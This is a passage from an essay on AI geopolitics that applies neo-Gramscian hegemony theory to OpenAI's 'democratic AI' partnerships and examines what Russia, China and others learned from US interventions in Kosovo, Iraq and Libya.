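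The table shows where computers are, but not who controls them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, again excluding smuggled chips, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A data centre in Malaysia or Brazil may therefore add to its host country's share in the table while an American company decides what runs there.

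### Having access and having a say

Vashistha's complaint, like most of this literature, combines two grievances that need different remedies. One is lack of access to AI, and the other is lack of say over how it works. Suppose a Kenyan hospital wants an AI system that can advise nurses in Swahili. It may be unable to get a good one because companies have put little effort into Swahili or because the price is too high. If it does get one, it probably has no say over what the system refuses to discuss, how much safety testing it had in Swahili or when the company may switch it off, because people in California have decided these things.

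Cheaper models and better language data would improve access, and the hospital can rent computing power over the internet without a data centre in Kenya. A country can also be central to the industry and still have little say. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations.

Access to rule-making is, if anything, more unequal than access to computing. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue open to every member. The dialogue gives those 118 countries a place to speak, but neither measure gives them power over the companies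 that build the models.

Supporters of a democratic lead could fairly reply that giving every government a vote would give many dictators one, and that ministries with no AI experts might write poor safety rules. But the United States could give other governments some say without giving them a veto. It could promise notice before it cuts off a country's access, let an independent panel hear the appeal, and pay for safety tests in languages that AI companies neglect. In describing a strategy for a democratic lead, Amodei says much more about sharing benefits than about sharing decisions of this kind.

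### Are selective rules worth having?

Small states often defend rules that critics call colonial. Three days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Kenya's ambassador to the UN, Martin Kimani, told the Security Council that colonial powers had drawn Africa's borders without regard for the peoples they divided. African governments had kept those borders anyway, he said, because redrawing them would have meant endless wars. He asked Russia to show the same restraint and condemned powerful states, including members of the Council, for breaking international law. His speech is a good short answer to the argument from origins because it shows how a rule that came from an empire can still protect the people the empire once ruled.

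Small countries also use the law against large ones, with mixed results. In 1986 Nicaragua won a case at the International Court of Justice over American support for armed rebels and the mining of its harbours. The United States ignored the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Mauritius had more success at the same court, which advised in 2019 that Britain should give up the Chagos Islands. In 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand them over but keep control of the island with a joint British and American military base.

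Selective enforcement can be better than none. A town whose police arrest burglars but never the mayor's relatives probably has fewer burglaries than a town without police. The arrangement fails if the relatives commit burglaries, or if the mayor uses the police against political opponents. With AI, enforcing rules against most countries could still stop a terrorist group from getting a dangerous model, which would benefit everyone. But the most dangerous systems would belong to the country doing the enforcing, so the exemption would cover much of the risk.

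Concentration need not come from domination either. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and will spend about 75 percent more in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Researchers also move to the United States by choice, and the Carnegie Endowment counts a net gain of 2,145 for it in the 2025 sample. Government policy matters too, since Washington limits which countries can buy the best chips, but money and talent explain a great deal. This is a good reply to the charge that the United States took its lead unfairly. But other countries cannot tell from how the United States gained its lead how it will use it, and they would depend on it just as much if the lead were unfair.

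Some governments hope that a stronger China will loosen that dependence. Competition between two suppliers can lower prices, and a Chinese company that has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, cannot take back the copies. Both help with access, but neither gives Kenya a say in how Chinese or American companies train their next models. The two countries together employed 73 percent of the researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's sample in 2022 and 75 percent in 2025, by which time China had overtaken the United States.

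## Can dominance rest on consent, and is "democratic AI" an example?

A country can depend on American AI and be content with that. Realists would explain its cooperation by self-interest or a lack of choice, and many postcolonial scholars would point to rules that strong states wrote. A third group of critics, the neo-Gramscians, think the contentment needs explaining too. In their view, a leader is most secure under hegemony by consent, where others come to see its interests as the general interest and it rarely has to threaten anyone.

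The idea comes from Antonio Gramsci, who led the Italian Communist Party until Mussolini's police arrested him in November 1926. In his prison notebooks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he used "hegemony" for the "intellectual and moral leadership" that embeds a ruling class across society. He wanted to know why revolution had succeeded in Russia and failed in Italy. He concluded that little besides the state held up the old order in Russia, so revolutionaries won by seizing the state. Seizing the state would not have been enough in western Europe, because schools, churches, newspapers and clubs taught people to expect the existing order to continue.

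The ruling class had to make concessions to win this consent. In northern Europe, owners gave workers enough to make capitalism acceptable to them, and these concessions sometimes led to social democracy. The ruling class kept force in reserve for the few who still refused. Gramsci described this combination of consent and force with Machiavelli's image of power as a centaur, half man and half beast.

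### From Italian politics to world politics

Robert Cox applied these ideas to world politics in two essays of 1981 and 1983. The second has also appeared in Spanish, as *Gramsci, hegemonía y relaciones internacionales* (Cox, 2016). For Cox, a leading state is hegemonic only if it founds an order that looks universal and that most states within its reach find compatible with their own interests. In his account, Britain was hegemonic in this sense from about 1845 to 1875, and the United States from 1945 to about 1965. Free trade and the gold standard suited Britain as the leading industrial country, but it presented them as doctrines for everyone, and its navy could act against weaker countries that broke the rules of the market.

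Three of Gramsci's concepts help to explain how such an order lasts. The first is the *historic bloc*, an alliance of social groups together with the institutions and ideas that bind them. *The Neo-Gramscians in the Study of International Relations* (McNally, 2017) describes the postwar bloc. Governments, businesses and trade unions made three-way agreements, and mass production paid for welfare states. Trade was open, but governments could still protect jobs. Many workers therefore had good reason to support an order led by American business.

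*Common sense* is the set of beliefs that makes an arrangement seem natural. In Cox's example, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended monetarism, the policy of fighting inflation by controlling the money supply. Its advice strengthened politicians who worried most about inflation against those who worried more about unemployment. A choice that helped some people and hurt others came to look like sound economics.

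Gramsci called the absorption of critics through partial concessions *trasformismo*. Cox compares hegemony to a pillow, which absorbs the blows until the attacker finds it comfortable. For example, poor countries once used "self-reliance" to mean developing independently of the world economy. International agencies adopted the word but used it for programmes that helped villagers provide their own welfare and discouraged them from moving to the cities.

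Stephen Gill, another neo-Gramscian, studied the order that followed when the postwar settlement broke down in the 1970s. Under what he calls "new constitutionalism", bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank monitor whether governments keep to free-market rules and penalise those that do not, so governments learn to police themselves. Voters find it much harder to replace these rules than to replace a government.

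For realists, a state can be hegemonic even if everyone else resents its rules. Cox thinks such dominance is necessary for hegemony but not sufficient. So if the leading state's power declines, realists expect its rules to weaken too, while neo-Gramscians like Cox expect people to keep following them for a while out of conviction or habit. The survival of Western institutions after 1991, which Ikenberry stresses, is compatible with both views, because American power had not declined.

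Cox and Ikenberry describe much of the same history. Ikenberry sees American concessions as limits on American power, while Cox thinks they helped that power last because they left the leading groups' vital interests alone. A concession can both limit power and prolong it. Cox also expects consent to be strong at the centre of an order and weak at its edges, which fits the contrast between West Germany and Guatemala during the Cold War.

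### What OpenAI offers and what it asks

"Democratic AI" looks like a good candidate for this theory. On 7 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced its OpenAI for Countries programme to help spread it. The company offered to help governments build data centres on their own soil and adapt ChatGPT to their languages and cultures. It would also raise a fund for local start-ups, partly with its own money. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

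OpenAI's documents and its reported advice to the US government use "democratic" in at least three ways. In the announcement, democratic AI protects democratic principles, which means that people are free to choose how they use it, governments cannot use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. In a companion paper on security, OpenAI writes of a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI", which ties the word to where the AI is built. Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI had told the US government that every country except China and a few of its allies was democratically aligned.

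The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that does not allow political parties, but OpenAI still described the programme as "rooted in democratic values". OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a deal in which partners would build a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due to start operating in 2026. The Emirates would also invest in Stargate's American sites and make ChatGPT available nationwide.

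The UAE qualifies as democratic only if "democratic" refers to where the AI comes from or which side a country is on. The announcement lists government among the sectors that will use OpenAI's tools, but it contains no condition to stop that government from using them to amass control. OpenAI says in its principles for national security partnerships that it will refuse any partner's uses that conflict with those principles, and that it may suspend a partnership. This is a useful safeguard, but OpenAI decides when to apply it. There is a reasonable case for the Emirati deal, since the country might otherwise have turned to Chinese suppliers and its people may benefit from ChatGPT. But that case is based on rivalry and access, and it would apply equally to any friendly dictatorship.

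By January 2026 eleven countries had joined the programme, according to RTÉ, and George Osborne, a former British finance minister, was in charge of it. The deals varied considerably. Estonia was putting an educational version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools, while Norway, like the Emirates, was getting data centres. Around that time OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* described the programme as fitting "local needs, institutions, and priorities", a more modest pitch than one about a contest between political systems.

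In November 2026 OpenAI signed a memorandum with Chile, with support from the US Commerce Department's export programme, to train civil servants and help start-ups. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, reported that the memorandum was non-binding and set no investment.

### How Cox's theory would explain it

Hegemony by consent begins when a leading group presents its own interest as everyone's. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that he wanted the whole world to use American technology, from the chips up to services like ChatGPT. This is an ordinary commercial ambition that Washington shares, but the phrase "democratic AI" presents it as something any free country should want.

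The concessions also create allies inside the partner country. A ministry gets a data centre, founders get capital and schools get software. These groups then have their own reasons to defend the arrangement, even if the government changes. In Cox's terms, they could become part of a historic bloc that crosses borders.

The arrangement also needs a common sense that makes the alternatives look unreasonable. In *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (Axios, 2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. This leaves out other options governments have, such as buying from both sides, running a free model on their own computers or building one with their neighbours.

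Finally, the leader absorbs its critics' demands. Governments that worried about depending on American companies began to ask for "sovereign" AI. OpenAI offers to support a country's data sovereignty by storing its data locally, but the security paper says that nobody will get access to OpenAI's models without the company's direct approval. The company has good reason for this restriction, because a stolen model could end up with criminals or a hostile state. Even so, the partner gets sovereignty over its data but not over the model, much as "self-reliance" came to mean something that fit easily within the world economy.

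### Three different complaints

Critics of "democratic AI" have different kinds of domination in mind. In *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, published by Tech Policy Press, Hendrix (2025) is mainly concerned with states. He asks whether working closely with the US government can advance democracy abroad while democracy is faltering in the United States. He quotes Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who thinks American technology companies are helping to unravel the international order by supporting the Trump administration. He also quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who asks how a company partnered with a government will protect human rights when that government makes demands, a concern that would apply even if American democracy were healthy.

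The Decoder similarly complained that OpenAI's proposals for Europe contained few commitments from the company and gave Europe little to do except buy American-led AI and host its infrastructure.

Zuckerman (2025), in *Gramsci's Nightmare*, fears that language models will make one set of cultural values very hard to dislodge. Models learn from text, and the text online comes disproportionately from people who are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD"). His colleague Mohamed Atari put questions from a worldwide survey of values to several models and found that their answers resembled those of WEIRD people. Another colleague, from Kashmir, found that ChatGPT could start a good story about a young man in London but gave only generic poor-country details for one in Srinagar. As models write more of the internet, later models will learn from that text too.

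Zuckerman's best evidence also complicates his argument. Elon Musk wanted his chatbot, Grok, to agree with him, but his engineers resorted to clumsy written instructions, and for a time Grok brought up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions. If a billionaire struggles to put his own opinions into a model, models are poor tools for deliberately manufacturing consent. In Gramsci's theory, though, consent can form without anyone planning it, and Zuckerman argues that the bias comes from the texts models learn from. If so, a country could not escape the bias just by switching to another supplier whose model had learned from the same texts.

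He would rather see communities build their own systems. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media got 2,500 people to record 300 hours of speech in ten days, partly through a contest between canoe racing teams. The resulting model transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy. The archive is probably too small to train a large language model, so the project does not yet end Māori speakers' reliance on ChatGPT.

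The third complaint is about class. *Socialized Systems of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (*Systems*, 2025) describes a ruling "technological bloc" of large technology companies, venture capitalists, friendly policymakers and institutional users. Founders such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg supply its ideas, above all the belief that companies must lead progress. Chinese AI fractures this bloc but offers no real alternative, because its own variety of capitalism is behind it. On this view, Lehane's choice between democratic and autocratic AI matters less than who owns the systems in both countries. The article is a conceptual review and does not test whether users believe what the founders tell them.

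### Persuasion or a good product?

Estonia may have chosen ChatGPT for its schools because it was the best product on offer. Anyone who argues that Estonia's consent was manufactured needs a way to tell the two explanations apart. The neo-Gramscian version of the argument makes this difficult because its proponents can interpret generous terms as a concession, harsh terms as coercion and a successful protest as absorption. Observing one of these outcomes doesn't support the theory if any outcome would fit it.

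A survey experiment could help. Suppose researchers show officials in several countries the same AI contract, labeled "democratic AI" for half of them. Half of each group also read a plain account of the terms, including who controls the model, who can cut off access and what the country has to invest. The table gives invented results for the share of officials who would sign.

| | Contract only | Contract and plain account of terms |
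|---|---|---|
| No label | 50% | 48% |
| "Democratic AI" label | 70% | 50% |

The label adds 20 percentage points when officials know little and only 2 when they know the terms. Much of the consent therefore depended on their not knowing the terms. If all four figures were close to 50 percent, the officials would be judging the product. If the label still added 20 points among informed officials, they might sincerely and sensibly prefer a supplier from a democracy, or they might have absorbed the leader's common sense so thoroughly that information no longer affects it. Gramsci was most interested in the second possibility, but the experiment could not distinguish it from the first.

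A government acting as an informed buyer compares suppliers, bargains over terms and leaves when the terms get worse, while a persuaded one makes excuses for the supplier. So far, OpenAI's partners look more like informed buyers. They negotiated very different deals, and Chile committed to almost nothing. Hendrix cites reports that European leaders were reconsidering their reliance on American technology, and India hoped to offer a third way. The Emirati deal gave the country's rulers one of the world's larger computing clusters, so they are unlikely to have signed because they admire democracy.

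Carney's admission that Canada went along with a story it knew to be partly false supports the same conclusion. A neo-Gramscian could answer that ordinary Canadians believed the story even if their officials did not. That may be true, but the theory would then be about what voters believe, and evidence about what governments sign would not settle it.

The phrase "democratic AI" may have been aimed largely at Americans. OpenAI needed Washington's approval to build advanced data centres abroad, and the security paper says the company was talking to the officials who oversee export controls. Senators who might object to sending powerful chips to the Gulf could find the phrase reassuring.

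Still, a purchase can turn into consent later. Pupils who learn with ChatGPT and civil servants who train on it will get used to how it explains things and may stop thinking of it as a choice. Schools were one of Gramsci's main examples of how consent forms. Estonia could check for this by asking every few years whether its schools could still change supplier and whether anyone had seriously considered it.

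### Can there be consent without a shared state?

Many scholars doubt that Gramsci's ideas fit world politics at all. Randall Germain and Michael Kenny made the most influential case for this view in 1998, and Ives and Short (2012) summarize and respond to it in *On Gramsci and the international*. Gramsci defined the state as political society (roughly, the government) plus civil society. Germain and Kenny argued that to apply his concept of hegemony to relations between countries, the neo-Gramscians would need an international state made up of a global political society and a global civil society. They also thought that Cox's followers had read too much coherence into Gramsci's unfinished notes.

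Ives and Short reply that Gramsci never separated domestic from international politics. He wrote about the Catholic Church and the Rotary Club, both of which shaped opinion across borders, and he explained the growth of national states by their place in a wider world. This is a good defence of Gramsci as an international thinker, but part of the objection still holds. Italian workers could strike against their employers and, for a time, vote against their rulers, so the ruling class had to offer them something. A Kenyan nurse who uses an American model has no vote in the United States and little to withhold from OpenAI, so the company can win her consent by offering less.

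McNally instead criticizes neo-Gramscians for writing as though a global elite imposed its policies from above, and so underrating national governments and the resistance of their citizens. The variety of OpenAI's deals supports his argument. Estonia's government, for example, had its own plans for its schools and did not need OpenAI to persuade it that education matters.

Supporters of "democratic AI" can also reply that the slogan can be useful to OpenAI and still be partly true. We know what Altman wants because he said it in public to senators who could question him. Hendrix could publish an attack on OpenAI without going to prison. American courts can rule against the government, and voters can remove it. China's Communist Party faces no comparable check, and a foreign government can sensibly consider that when choosing between suppliers.

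In August 2026, OpenAI launched an initiative to give oversight bodies the tools and expertise to supervise how governments use AI for national security (OpenAI, *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*). The company has a commercial interest in how those bodies see its products, but a legislature that understands AI is still better able to restrain the government.

These checks protect Americans most directly. They would help an Emirati dissident only if somebody in Washington took up the case, because the computing cluster in Abu Dhabi does not give the UAE a free press or an independent parliament. OpenAI could make the label "democratic AI" more accurate by publishing what each partner government has agreed not to do with its models and letting outsiders verify compliance.

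## What did rivals learn from Kosovo, Iraq and Libya?

Since 1991 Russia, China and North Korea have watched the United States use force against weaker governments, and their officials often cite Kosovo, Iraq and Libya as reasons to distrust American promises. If these officials mean what they say, China's leaders would at first put little trust in an American guarantee to leave China alone after the United States had won the AI race. But governments also cite other countries' wrongs to excuse their own, so their public complaints are weak evidence of what they believe.

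Private remarks are better evidence of what rivals learned than public ones, and risky or expensive changes in behaviour are better still. As Trager (2010) notes in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, states that come to see another state as hostile often realign their alliances, build arms, mobilise troops or even strike first. The change must also come after the war, since a government that was already doing something in 2006 cannot have learned to do it from Libya in 2011.

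### Kuwait, 1991

The Gulf War, the first big American war of the period, best supports the case made by defenders of American power. After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council authorised force to reverse the invasion. The Soviet Union voted in favour and China abstained. The American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out, and President George H. W. Bush stopped the ground war without marching on Baghdad.

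George H. W. Bush and his adviser Brent Scowcroft later wrote that going further in the 1991 Gulf War would have exceeded the UN mandate and broken up the coalition. They also wanted Iraq to remain strong enough to balance Iran, so their restraint suited American interests. It did not protect the Iraqis whom Bush had encouraged to rise up, and Saddam Hussein's army crushed them. Still, the United States had promised a limited war and fought one.

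The 1991 Gulf War was the most clearly lawful American war of the period, but it still alarmed Chinese officers, many of whom had expected the Americans to get bogged down. In 1993 China adopted a new military strategy for local wars fought with high technology, one of the largest changes in its strategy. The political scientist Taylor Fravel treats the Gulf War as a main cause in his history of Chinese strategy, *Active Defense* (2019). China's generals were reacting to how easily the United States had won, which fits Waltz's view that unbalanced power worries others whoever holds it.

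### Kosovo, 1999

By early 1999 Serbian forces under Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, were driving ethnic Albanians out of their villages in Kosovo, a Serbian province. Russia would have vetoed a UN Security Council resolution authorising force, so NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without one. NATO said it wanted to stop the expulsions, but at first they got much worse. Serbian forces drove out some 850,000 people during the bombing, most of whom went home soon after Milošević gave in. Human Rights Watch estimated that NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians.

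An independent commission led by Richard Goldstone and Carl Tham called NATO's war over Kosovo "illegal but legitimate". The war was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but the commission thought it legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. The commission also wanted governments to agree on criteria for such cases, so that states could not simply declare their own wars legitimate, but governments have never agreed on binding ones. Russia could easily see the verdict as an exemption that NATO had granted itself, though NATO had more support than this suggests. When Russia proposed a resolution to stop the bombing, only China and Namibia voted with it, and the other twelve members of the Council voted against.

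The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, whose header misdates the call to 1998, records what President Boris Yeltsin told President Bill Clinton on 24 March 1999, just before the first strikes. The Russian parliament had been due to ratify START II, a treaty cutting nuclear weapons, on 6 April. Yeltsin said this would no longer happen, and that Russians would now "have a bad attitude with regard to America and with NATO". He recalled how hard he had worked to turn them towards the West. The call was private, so he was not trying to impress voters, but he had a reason to exaggerate because he was still trying to talk Clinton out of the strikes.

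Relations were damaged, but not for as long as Yeltsin feared. A month later he proposed that the two governments arrange a settlement together, according to a transcript from the Clinton Library (1999). The Russian parliament ratified START II the next year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Russia shared intelligence on the Taliban and accepted American bases in Central Asia, which suggests it had not come to see the United States as a permanent enemy.

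Russia's military planning changed more durably. In the summer of 1999 its army rehearsed using nuclear weapons to stop a conventional attack from the West. A new doctrine in 2000 allowed Russia to answer a large conventional attack with nuclear weapons if its security was in critical danger. Kosovo was probably one cause, because NATO had just shown what it could do from the air to a country without nuclear weapons. But Russia's conventional forces were also decaying, and *Clinton, Yeltsin, and the Hope for a New Partnership* notes that the bombing began only weeks after Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined NATO. It is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

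On 7 May 1999 an American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Clinton apologised, and his officials explained that the CIA had picked the wrong building from an outdated map. Many Chinese did not believe this, and crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing. The Chinese government suspended military exchanges and talks on human rights with Washington, and sped up a secret programme of advanced weapons, named 995 after the month of the bombing. Yet in November it agreed terms with Washington for joining the World Trade Organization. Chinese leaders seem to have concluded that they should arm against the United States while continuing to trade with it.

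### Iraq, 2003

President George W. Bush justified the invasion of Iraq mainly by claiming that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. In November 2002 the Security Council had unanimously passed a resolution giving Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The American ambassador assured the other members that it contained no "hidden triggers" for war. The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a second resolution to authorise force, but they could not get enough votes, and France and Russia were ready to veto it. The three governments withdrew the draft, and the invasion went ahead. Their lawyers argued that resolutions from 1990 and 1991 still authorised force, but most international lawyers disagreed.

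American inspectors later found that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in the 1990s. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Bush may have sincerely believed that Iraq still had the weapons, but that would not much reassure another government that Washington considered an enemy, because it would have to worry about American mistakes as well as American ambitions.

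Russia opposed the Iraq war alongside France and Germany, but Vladimir Putin did not treat it as a reason to break with Washington. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2003), he told Bush privately two days before the invasion that international law did not provide for regime change and that nobody should replace it with "the law of force". But he also called the two countries' relationship more important than the disagreement and promised not to belittle his friendship with Bush in public. They discussed the best time for the Russian parliament to approve their latest arms treaty. Bush still called Putin a friend when they met at Camp David that September (*Remarks by President Vladimir Putin and President George W. Bush*, 2003).

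Four years later, in *Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference on Security Policy* (2007), Putin sounded very different, accusing the United States of an "almost uncontained hyper use of force". He argued that nobody felt safe because nobody could rely on international law for protection, and that this drove some countries to seek weapons of mass destruction. He said that only the United Nations could make the use of force legitimate.

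PONARS Eurasia (2017) points out that Russian officials had made most of the speech's points before, and Putin complained at least as much about NATO's expansion and American missile defences in Europe as about Iraq. His private conversations with Bush, released in 2025 after a lawsuit by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, suggest similar priorities. By the archive's account, they grew more difficult above all over missile defence and American intentions in the former Soviet republics. At their last meeting, in 2008, Putin warned that bringing Ukraine into NATO would cause a long confrontation, as Hyra (2026) recounts in *A guy I'd like to be in the same trench with*. He was evidently more troubled by what the United States might place near Russia's borders than by its actions in Iraq.

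Putin's later conduct also makes it hard to believe that he was defending the rule. Eighteen months after Munich, Russia sent its army deep into Georgia without UN approval. In 2014 he cited Kosovo to justify annexing Crimea, and on the morning he invaded Ukraine in 2022 he listed Belgrade, Iraq and Libya among the West's offences. He may have sincerely concluded that strong states ignore the law when it suits them, and also used that conclusion as an excuse.

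### Libya, 2011

Libya changed how rivals voted more than Kosovo or Iraq did, because they had let the intervention go ahead. In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's army was closing in on the rebel city of Benghazi, and the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. Security Council Resolution 1973 authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten members voted in favour, and Russia, China, India, Brazil and Germany abstained. Either Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution. China's spokeswoman said China had abstained out of respect for Arab and African support for the measure, according to Ahram Online's *China and North Korea call for immediate cease-fire in Libya*.

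In *Statement Regarding Use of Force in Libya* (2011), published by the US military command for Africa (AFRICOM), an American official described the strikes as "limited in their nature, duration, and scope". President Barack Obama said that widening the mission to include regime change would be a mistake. But in mid-April he and the leaders of Britain and France wrote that NATO should keep up its operations while Gaddafi was in power. In October NATO aircraft hit the convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing, and rebels caught and killed him. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that an operation to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change.

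Overthrowing Gaddafi was a new mission, and NATO did not go back to the Security Council for a vote on it. NATO's defenders can say that nobody could have protected Libyan civilians for long while his army kept attacking them, and that may well be true. Russia's leaders had already disagreed over the original resolution. Putin, then prime minister, compared it to a medieval call to crusade, and President Dmitry Medvedev publicly rebuked him. The way the war ended made Medvedev's cooperation look naive.

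In October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a UN Security Council resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters. The Russian ambassador told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. The two countries' voting record can be used to test whether he meant this.

| Security Council vote | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Force to free Kuwait, 1990 | For (as the Soviet Union) | Abstained |
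| Force to restore Haiti's elected president, 1994 | For | Abstained |
| Force to restore order in East Timor, September 1999 | For | For |
| Force to protect civilians in Libya, March 2011 | Abstained | Abstained |
| Condemning Syria's government, October 2011 | Veto | Veto |
| Force to help Mali's government against rebels, 2012 | For | For |

Russia and China both continued to support some interventions. China backed the force for East Timor only four months after the bombing of its embassy, and both countries approved one for Mali a year after Gaddafi's death. The governments concerned had agreed to the troops, though Indonesia did so under heavy pressure. After Libya, Russia and China mainly refused to support measures against a government that Western countries wanted to remove. They blocked even the first step against Syria's government, a draft resolution that did not authorise force.

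Russia sold arms to Syria and had a naval base there, so it would probably have protected President Bashar al-Assad even without the Libya intervention. China's veto is better evidence that Libya mattered, because China had little at stake in Syria and had rarely used its veto before, though it may also have wanted to support Russia. Brazil drew a more constructive lesson. In November 2011 it proposed that the Council should monitor how states used the force it authorised. This might have made another resolution like 1973 possible, but Western governments showed little enthusiasm for it.

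Syrians suffered much of the harm that followed when the United States went beyond what it had promised in Libya. Syria's civil war killed several hundred thousand of them over the next decade, and the Security Council never authorised force to protect them. A modest resolution might not have saved many lives, but the American conduct in Libya made it easier for Assad's protectors to refuse one.

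### Gaddafi's surrendered weapons

Rivals could also have drawn a lesson about disarmament from the Libyan war. In December 2003 Gaddafi had agreed to give up his chemical weapons programme and his nuclear programme, which was far from producing a bomb. In return Washington restored diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, but it never signed a treaty guaranteeing his safety.

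On 22 March 2011, three days into the bombing, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said that the Americans had used "sweet words" about security to coax Libya into disarming and had then attacked it. He added that Libya had proved North Korea right to build up its military strength. Griswold (2011) quotes the statement in *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*, a sympathetic article in a communist newspaper.

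He was defending a choice that his government had already made. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, and it had rejected Libya's example while that example still looked attractive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR 2011). It had made a similar argument in 2003, when it said that Iraq's acceptance of inspections had helped bring on a war. North Korea would have made the statement on Libya whatever it privately believed, so, as in the Bayes example, we can learn little from it.

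Libya may still have made it harder for North Korea to change its mind, because any official who wanted to trade the weapons for better relations now had to explain what had happened to Gaddafi. After a third nuclear test in 2013, state media spoke of the "tragic consequences" for countries that abandoned their programmes halfway, as TRANSCEND Media Service reported in *North Korea Cites 'Tragedy' of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*. The clearest sign that this fear was more than propaganda came in 2022, when North Korea passed a law providing for automatic nuclear retaliation if an enemy attacked its leadership. The law also endangers North Korea, because a false alarm could trigger the retaliation.

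Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also mocked Gaddafi in March 2011 for handing his nuclear equipment to the West. Four years later Iran nevertheless accepted strict limits on its own nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief, so Libya's example was evidently not enough to prevent a deal when the terms were good. President Donald Trump left that deal in 2018, Iran expanded its programme again, and American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

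Libya's bargain is the closest of these cases to the deal China would be offered under lead-then-share plans. A weaker state gave up something that might have protected it in exchange for better relations. An American official could fairly say that nobody had promised to stand by while Gaddafi attacked his own cities. But a Chinese official reading Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference would want to know what emergency might release Washington from it.

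### Does past conduct matter in a crisis?

Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, would expect that official to spend little time on Libya. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he argues that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether their opponent has the power to carry it out now and enough at stake to want to, not by whether the opponent kept its word in the past.

Britain and France gave way to Hitler several times in the 1930s, so if past conduct mattered, German leaders should have taken each new threat less seriously. Press (2004) found in *The Credibility of Power* that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. He found the same pattern in how American officials judged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass without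 acting. Oddly, as a HuffPost article on the theory noted, leaders still fight to protect their own reputations while paying little attention to anyone else's.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answer that the contrast is misleading, because governments often infer another country's interests from its past behaviour. In *Revisiting Reputation*, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face a new challenge. Much of reputation's effect may come before a crisis starts, when a government decides whether to provoke one, and Press's method would miss that. A later review, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), by Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, reports that scholars were moving towards agreement that reputation matters, at least under some conditions.

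Both sides in this debate have mostly studied threats, but rivals say they doubt American promises. After Iraq, few governments doubted that the United States would carry out its threats. Every demand backed by a threat includes a promise not to attack a government that complies, so a leader who expects an attack whatever he does has little reason to give in. A critic replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks noted that Saddam Hussein believed the American threat and resisted anyway. Saddam had also let the inspectors back in, and Putin told Bush it would be unfair to say that the Iraqis had done nothing.

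Press thinks leaders give little weight to past behavior when they judge threats. If they judge promises the same way, neither the invasion of Iraq nor the restraint of 1991 would do much to change how Chinese leaders see American promises about AI. They would still face the commitment problem, because it comes from America's AI lead rather than its record.

Press's argument explains rivals' weapons decisions in these cases fairly well, but their UN votes less well. China rewrote its military strategy even after a lawful war, and Putin worried most about missiles near his borders. But China's vote changed between March and October 2011, although neither the balance of power nor its interests in Syria had changed much. The most obvious explanation is how NATO had used the Libya resolution.

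### Venezuela and Iran, 2026

In September 2025 the United States began lethal strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs from Latin America (Chin, Lin and colleagues 2026, *Timeline of Boat Strikes and Related Actions*). On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in Venezuela, seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The operation killed dozens of Venezuelan soldiers (Garcia Cano 2026, *Venezuela's military buries soldiers killed in Maduro operation*). Trump announced that the United States would temporarily "run" the country.

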